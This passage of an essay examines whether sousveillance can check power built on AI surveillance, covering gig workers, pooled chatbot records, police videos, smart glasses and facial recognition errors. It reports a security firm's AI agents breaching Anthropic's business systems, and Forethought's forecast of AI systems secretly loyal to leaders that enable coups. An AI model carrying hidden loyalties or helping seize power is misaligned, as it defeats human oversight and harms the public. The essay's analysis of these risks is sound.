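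Anyone can read the AI Incident Database, a collection of harms involving AI, and submit cases to it. But someone must first notice a harm and connect it to an AI system. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring model may never learn that a model was involved.

### What gig workers can see

Gig workers have gone further than most people in watching companies that run on software. Platforms and clients track them with location data, screen recordings and keystroke logs, and some workers now collect data in return. In *Designing Sousveillance Tools for Gig Workers*, De Los Santos, Do and colleagues (2024) interviewed workers and asked them to help design new tools. All the participants had already tried some form of sousveillance.

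Much watching from below is simple, such as saving chat logs, taking screenshots or keeping dashcam footage. There are also dedicated tools. Para, which Uber workers created, keeps an independent record of drivers' hours. We Are Dynamo lets people who do small online tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk pool their reviews of clients.

Other tools compare what a ride-hailing platform charges passengers with what it pays drivers. Suppose a passenger pays $30 and the driver receives $18. Only the platform sees both numbers. A driver who asks the passenger learns that the platform kept 40% of that fare, but that trip might be unusual. If 500 drivers pool their trips, they can find out whether 40% is typical and whether it varies by time of day or neighbourhood.

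Workers told De Los Santos and colleagues that sousveillance takes time and raises privacy problems of its own. It may also break platform rules, and a worker who annoys a client or the platform can lose work. But sousveillance often improved trust between workers and clients because they communicated better.

The same paper describes two Amazon employees who organised a large study of how the company monitored its staff. Shortly after they published it, Minnesota required large employers to be open about quotas and work-speed metrics. The timing doesn't prove that the study caused the law, but if it did help, the workers gained most when a legislature used their findings to impose a legal duty on employers. That would be evidence against the view that regulation merely pacifies people.

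Pooling should transfer well to AI. Suppose a chatbot makes a dangerous error in one conversation in a million. Someone who has 300 conversations with it has about a 0.03% chance of encountering the error. If 10,000 such people pool their records, they have 3 million conversations, and the chance that the error appears at least once is:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Someone still has to recognise the error, which may be harder for chatbot users than for drivers. A driver understands a figure like $18, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction may not know that the answer is wrong. The pooled records would also contain many private conversations, so the group would need to protect them better than a list of fares.

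A bigger gap is that users only have access to the models a developer releases. Pooling their observations would not tell them about a stronger model that the company uses only for its own research. To learn about such a model, the public depends on employees, auditors or legal requirements such as the internal-use summaries in SB 53.

### What a camera cannot show

Anyone could understand the beating that George Holliday filmed, but an untrained viewer could learn nothing from a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. Even a specialist with a full copy of the weights would have to run experiments to learn what the model can do, and might still miss a behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. The model's written reasoning is only a partial guide.

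Publishing the weights at least lets outsiders run those experiments without asking permission, but it doesn't make the company transparent. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all had openly available flagship models in the 2025 index, yet they averaged only 30 points.

Experts are also scarce, and AI companies hire many of them. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the transparency index, joined Google in October 2025. The team had already finalised the scores, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions, so there is no reason to doubt the results. But Mann's argument depends on a steady supply of outsiders who understand the technology, and AI companies can outbid almost anyone for them.

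Openness can also make systems less secure. A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, and a detailed account of a safeguard may help someone defeat it. Security researchers partly solve this problem by reporting a flaw privately and publishing it only after the maker has had time to fix it.

Outsiders who find flaws in AI software can't always get them fixed quickly. Researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that connects AI assistants to other systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that vendors had fixed the five flaws the researchers had made public, but many of those reported privately still awaited fixes. Publicity may have pressured the vendors, though the researchers may also have waited for fixes before publishing.

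### The Cathedral dispute

Alt Security reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems, but Cathedral, another security startup, got into some of them. In October 2026, Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in less than 12 hours, through other companies' business software. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that, according to Cathedral, the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

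Anthropic confirmed limited access but said that source code, model weights and customers' conversations with Claude were never exposed. It told reporters that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also said that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications and hadn't disclosed all of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

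Chowdhary says the test was part of Anthropic's authorised vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outside researchers test the company's systems and report what they find. Cathedral's report was still a draft in late October, and outsiders could not tell from the public accounts how serious the intrusion was.

This probably does not count as watching from below. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that former members of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, that investors value it at $1.4 billion, and that it has contracts with at least three federal agencies. Musk also controls a rival AI developer, though the published accounts do not show that he had any part in the test. Cathedral has its own conflict of interest, because a security startup gains when people are alarmed.

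Anthropic's ordinary employees, whose pay and messages the agents could access, probably had the least power in the story. Their position was much like that of the passers-by in front of Mann's camera, except that the employees couldn't see what was watching them.

The intrusion also revealed little about AI safety. The security executive Alex Stamos, in Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), called connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone, so many firms with no AI models might have fared no better. The incident probably wouldn't have triggered a report under SB 53 either, since the law counts unauthorised access to model weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury.

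Yet someone trying to hold a developer to account would most want to read records like the messages about advanced models. Mann's case for sousveillance doesn't justify taking them. He defends people's right to record what they can already see and hear, but Cathedral's agents had to enter private systems to find anything. An auditor with legal authority could ask for the same messages, leave the salary files alone and be bound by a duty of confidentiality to the staff.

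## Can watching back limit power built on AI surveillance?

Most people will be filmed by cameras that use AI, but will never deal with an AI developer's auditors. Watching back can restrain the cameras' owners when a court, an employer or voters will act on what people record. It achieves much less against someone who no longer needs their cooperation.

### What AI adds to a camera

A city with 10,000 cameras records 240,000 hours of video a day. Watching it all would take 30,000 people, each viewing one screen for eight hours. Nobody looked at most footage unless something had already happened, which gave people some accidental privacy. Software can search all the footage for one face, or raise an alarm while the person is still in view. *The evolution of surveillance technology* (Walker, 2025) reports that Delhi's police were preparing to extend facial recognition from localised operations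 to the whole city.

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) traced how computer vision research feeds into AI surveillance. They collected more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Among papers cited by at least one patent, the share cited by a surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents grew more than fivefold, while the number cited only by other patents stayed fairly stable.

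The team also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely, and found that 68% of them extracted data about human bodies or body parts. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, a later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2025, found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, whom some papers called "objects". Trinity College Dublin, where one of the researchers works, lists Microsoft as the top institution for work that contributes to surveillance, and the United States, China and the UK as the top countries.

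These figures don't show how much surveillance takes place. The team identified surveillance patents by searching for certain words, and many patents never become products. Extracting data about people is also a very broad category, which presumably includes software that helps a car avoid pedestrians.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Even a dictator who can see everything depends on soldiers, police officers and civil servants to carry out orders, and any of them might refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI more capable than humans could remove this dependence. Political and military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, so they would not need human supporters for a coup. The leaders of AI projects could also build systems secretly loyal to them, including military robots.

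This is a forecast, but it exposes a weakness in sousveillance. A video works only by persuading someone whose help the powerful need, such as a juror or a junior officer. Suppose 100 officers receive an unlawful order and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all 100 obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. One refusal may not stop a coup, but it may be enough to warn the public. A hundred copies of one AI model would not offer this protection, because they would probably all obey or all refuse.

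Secret loyalties are also hard to film. A recording of a robot following lawful orders doesn't show whose orders it would follow in a crisis, so someone would have to examine the system itself before the army deployed it.

### Ali and Mann's argument

Mann's own forecast is much more hopeful. Ali and Mann (2013), in *The inevitability of the transition from a surveillance-society to a veillance-society*, argue that widespread sousveillance is both good for societies and bound to come. Their argument goes roughly like this:

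1. People make more mutually beneficial deals when they run less risk of exploitation.
2. Sousveillance reduces that risk, because someone with a recording can prove what the other party promised or did.
3. Sousveillance also lets people prove facts about themselves or their goods that the other party couldn't otherwise check, which makes markets more efficient.
4. Societies that accept sousveillance will therefore be richer than societies that reject it.
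5. Practices with such advantages survive and spread, provided that current social and technological trends continue.
6. Widespread sousveillance is therefore both desirable and inevitable.

They add a moral argument about bureaucracies, which often make impersonal decisions on incomplete information. People who have documented their own actions are better able to challenge those decisions.

The legal philosopher John Danaher reconstructed the economic part of the argument in two posts for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He called the papers strangely written and poorly focused, but he tried to give the argument its best form.

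One of Danaher's doubts is about trust. Two chief executives negotiating a merger might insist on switching off their recorders as a gesture of good faith, so recording could prevent some deals while enabling others. Ali and Mann expect people to get used to sousveillance, as they have to CCTV. Danaher finds this circular. People will get used to sousveillance only if it spreads, and Ali and Mann expect it to spread because of its economic benefits, which are in dispute. A business deal also needs the consent of both sides, whereas CCTV owners never needed the consent of the people they filmed.

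His objection about bargaining power is more serious, and insurance is his main example. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of careful drivers, who each cost it $300 a year, and careless drivers, who each cost it $900. If it can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone $600 to break even. Careful drivers then start sharing recordings of their driving in return for a $300 premium. Once most of them have done so, nearly everyone left in the ordinary pool is careless, and its price rises towards $900. A careful driver who would rather not share recordings now pays about $600 a year more than one who does.

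In this example, the insurer ends up watching nearly everyone, although nobody made recording compulsory. The arrangement looks like sousveillance because the drivers own the cameras. Danaher concludes that Ali and Mann underestimate unequal bargaining power, and that several of their examples would produce coercive surveillance. He also doubts that better records would settle as many disputes as they expect, since lawyers still argue about constitutions whose drafting was documented in detail.

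### The surveillance–sousveillance plane

Mann and Ferenbok (2013), in *New Media and the power politics of sousveillance in a surveillance-dominated world*, classify societies on a "veillance plane", with the amount of surveillance on one axis and the amount of sousveillance on the other. The table draws on the regions listed in *In a Veillance Society, can we resist dataveillance of our selves?* by DATA-PSST, an academic project on surveillance and transparency. It also draws on Mann's definition of univeillance.

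| Region | Surveillance | Sousveillance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| McVeillance | Present | Forbidden | A station films its platforms but stops passengers from filming |
| Univeillance | Blocked | Possible | A protester sends a video by encrypted message |
| Counterveillance | Blocked | Blocked | A handbag reflects camera flashes and spoils the picture |
| Total veillance | Maximum | Maximum | Police and residents all film one another constantly |
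| Equiveillance | In balance with sousveillance | In balance with surveillance | Officials and citizens can check each other's accounts |

The insured drivers would score highly for sousveillance on this plane even though the insurer benefits most. The axes measure how much people watch, but not how easily they can act on what they see, which is probably the most important variable. Mann and Ferenbok seem to recognise this omission. In a passage quoted in *Veillant Panoptic Assemblage* (Bakir, 2015), they expect equiveillance where watching is extensive and "the power requirements to enact change from below are marginal".

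Bakir argues that people's recordings of themselves and others also flow through companies into state surveillance. A protester's video of a violent police officer could therefore help the police identify other people at the protest. Her argument draws on the documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, which describe how the US National Security Agency collected data from the servers of companies such as Google, Facebook and Apple.

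### Brin, Schneier and unequal power

The science fiction writer David Brin made the best-known case for mutual watching in his book *The Transparent Society*. Sauve, in *The Transparent Society, David Brin*, summarises the book's central comparison between two cities with cameras in every public place. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, everyone can, and police stations have cameras inside too. Brin thinks the cameras are coming anyway and prefers the second city.

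The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) replied in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* that equal disclosure doesn't help when the parties have unequal power. He gives the example of a police officer who asks for identification. The officer can use it to search databases, open a police record or put the person on a watch list. Seeing the officer's identification in return gives the person no comparable power.

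Schneier suggests thinking of existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth. He gives no numbers, but suppose that *x* pieces of information are worth *x*² to the officer and only *x* to the motorist. If each has 10 pieces about the other, they are worth 100 to the officer and 10 to the motorist. If both then disclose 10 more, the values rise to 400 and 20. Equal disclosure has increased the officer's advantage from 90 to 380.

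Mann has proposed almost the same exchange that Schneier rejects. In "Sousveillant Cities and Media", Mann and colleagues call for an app that would provide "Mutually Assured Identification", so that officials who demand someone's papers must also identify themselves. By Schneier's reasoning, this wouldn't make the two sides equal. It would still be useful, because people can complain much more easily about an officer whose name they know.

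Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, answers that free societies deal with unequal power by setting elites against each other and letting citizens pool their influence. A campaign group, for example, can raise its members' shared "Schneier exponent". If it raised the motorists' exponent to 2, equal disclosure would be fair again. Brin also suspects that the powerful would decide who counts as powerful enough to watch.

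Brin (2026) has since extended the idea to machines. He imagines AI systems diverse enough to check one another and stop any one of them from monopolising control. Diversity would help with the problem of the hundred identical officers, but only if the systems were independent and didn't collude.

Schneier's reply mainly weakens premise 2 of Ali and Mann's argument, that a recording protects the person who makes it from exploitation. A recording may do little to protect a weak party, and it may give a strong one more power. The reply doesn't weaken the prediction that recording will spread. As Danaher noticed, unequal power could even speed up the spread, since powerful companies can insist on recording. Ali and Mann could therefore be right that mutual watching is coming but wrong that it is desirable.

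A narrower defence of sousveillance survives, and Schneier largely shares it. He supports cameras pointed at the police and at officials who wield power over people, and thinks forced openness is generally good for governments and bad for ordinary citizens. This fits sousveillance in its original sense of watching from below, but does not support a society in which everybody records everybody.

### What recordings of the police have achieved

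Schneier himself describes a case in which watching back worked. In 2005, New York police arrested Erik Crespo, 17, over a shooting in a lift. A detective later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. After his lawyers produced the recording, prosecutors offered him seven years in prison instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges. A surveillance camera had already captured the shooting, but only Crespo's recording captured the interrogation.

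The 2003 paper by Mann and colleagues leaves out the federal convictions in the Rodney King case. In 1993, a jury found officers Stacey Koon and Laurence Powell guilty of violating King's civil rights, and a judge sentenced each to 30 months in prison. The state trial had failed with the same video, but federal prosecutors were willing to try again.

The murder of George Floyd in May 2020 shows that a recording can help punish police violence without preventing it. The Minneapolis police first described Floyd's death as a medical incident. A video by Darnella Frazier, a 17-year-old bystander, showed the officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on Floyd's neck, and a jury convicted Chauvin of murder in 2021. But Chauvin kept kneeling for about nine minutes while Frazier filmed openly from a short distance away.

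Research on police body cameras offers better evidence about officers' behaviour. In a randomised trial with more than 2,000 officers in Washington, DC, David Yokum and colleagues (2019) found that the cameras had no detectable effect on the use of force or on civilian complaints. Police departments own these cameras and control the footage, so bystanders' phones may have a different effect. Still, the trial is a good reason to doubt that a running camera alone makes officers behave better.

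Because of AI, viewers may also suspect that a genuine video is fake. Mann and colleagues proposed a partial solution called NEWStamp. A wearable projector shines the day's front page onto the scene while a camera films it, which shows that the recording is no older than the news. A cryptographic timestamp then shows that the recording existed by a certain time. The shorter the gap between the two, the less time anyone had to alter the video. The idea was clever when faking video took days, but someone with a fast video generator could add the front page to an invented scene within minutes.

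Officials can also gain support for surveillance when others present it as watching from below. *Big Brother's Bigger Brother* (Snyder, 2020) describes a plane that Baltimore's police flew in 2016 to track everyone in public view across the city, without telling residents. The trial ended in scandal, but in 2020 organisers from the city's low-income minority neighbourhoods got the programme restarted, partly by presenting it as sousveillance that could also track police officers. Whether it was sousveillance depended more on who could search the images than on who appeared in them.

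### Smart glasses and the people in front of them

In *Eye Am a Camera*, Mann predicted that camera glasses like his own and Google's would let ordinary people record authorities and shops, which were already recording them. Meta came to dominate the smart-glasses market, with more than 70% of global shipments in the first half of 2025, according to the research firm Counterpoint.

In 2001 Mann required that the wearer own, operate and control the device. Someone who buys Meta's glasses owns the frames and decides when to take a picture, but Meta keeps much of the control. When the wearer asks the AI assistant about something in view, the glasses send an image to Meta's servers. In 2025 the company removed the setting that let owners stop it from storing their voice recordings, although owners could still delete the recordings afterwards. If the glasses fully met Mann's condition, the manufacturer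 could not change such a setting after the sale.

DATA-PSST asks when a selfie uploaded to the cloud stops being sousveillance. A reasonable answer is when someone else can search it without the owner's permission. By that standard, thousands of people wearing such glasses could give a company a network of eye-level cameras, and a government could demand the recordings without installing any cameras itself.

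Bystanders have a different complaint, which would remain even if the wearer had full control. They haven't agreed to appear in the recording and may not notice the small light that shows the camera is on. In 2024, two Harvard students connected Meta's glasses to a face search engine and showed how to identify strangers in public and look up their home addresses. The students meant this as a warning, but a stalker could use the same method.

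Mann replies that bans on wearable cameras won't work and would hurt people who depend on them. In a declaration published by Engadget (2015), his Veillance Foundation states that these cameras are easy to hide, so a ban burdens only those who need one to see and understand their surroundings. According to the University of Toronto, Mann also argued that shops use cameras to protect five-cent sweets and that people deserve at least as much protection.

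The claim that bans are futile is weak. Secret filming in changing rooms is also hard to detect, and few people would legalise it. Mann's argument about people who depend on their glasses is stronger, but their needs justify less than he wants. A person with poor sight may need glasses that enlarge a face or recognise a friend, but this doesn't require keeping every stranger's face or sending it to a company. The law could permit processing on the device while restricting storage, uploading and the identification of strangers.

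### One person flagged by an AI system

Mann's proposals on evidence would give people a claim to recordings held by those who watch them. Suppose a railway station's facial recognition system wrongly matches a commuter to a photograph of a wanted thief, and police officers hold her for an hour. The station forbids passengers to film. The proposal by Mann and colleagues would require the data to be open because the police could use it against her, and would treat the ban on filming as spoliation of evidence.

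The station's video would be of limited help to her, because it correctly shows her walking through the barrier and the mistake lies in matching her to the thief. To challenge the match, she needs the thief's photograph, the similarity score, the score that triggers an alarm and the name of whoever confirmed the match.

She also needs the system's error rate. Suppose it scans 100,000 faces a day, wrongly matches one in 10,000 and correctly spots the two wanted people who pass through. About 10 of its 12 daily alarms are then false. Based on the alarm alone, the chance that she is the thief is about one in six, but an officer who has heard that the system is 99.99% accurate may feel almost certain. Her own camera couldn't have revealed the error rate, though it might have recorded what the officers said or shown that she was elsewhere during the theft.

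Opening the file to everyone, as Mann and colleagues want, would publicise her detention and the photograph of a suspect who may never have been convicted. Giving the file only to her and her lawyer would serve the same purpose with much less harm.

Treating the filming ban as spoliation is harder to justify. When a party destroys evidence, an American court can sometimes tell jurors to assume that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. But the commuter never made a recording, so there was nothing to destroy. Bollier describes a stricter version of Mann's idea, in which courts would refuse to admit surveillance recordings from anyone who had banned people from making their own. Mann compares such a recording to a contract without a countersigned copy.

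Excluding the footage could easily backfire. The station's video might be the commuter's best alibi if the theft happened somewhere else while she was on the platform. A passenger assaulted there could also lose the only recording of the attack because of a policy they had no part in making. A better rule would stop the station from relying on its footage in its own disputes with people it had prevented from filming, but let everyone else use it.

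Even that rule would matter only if the dispute reached court. The commuter has already lost an hour, and a shop's system might prompt a guard to follow someone or turn them away at the door. A duty to tell people that a system has flagged them would probably do more good than a rule about evidence, because people can't request a file they don't know exists.
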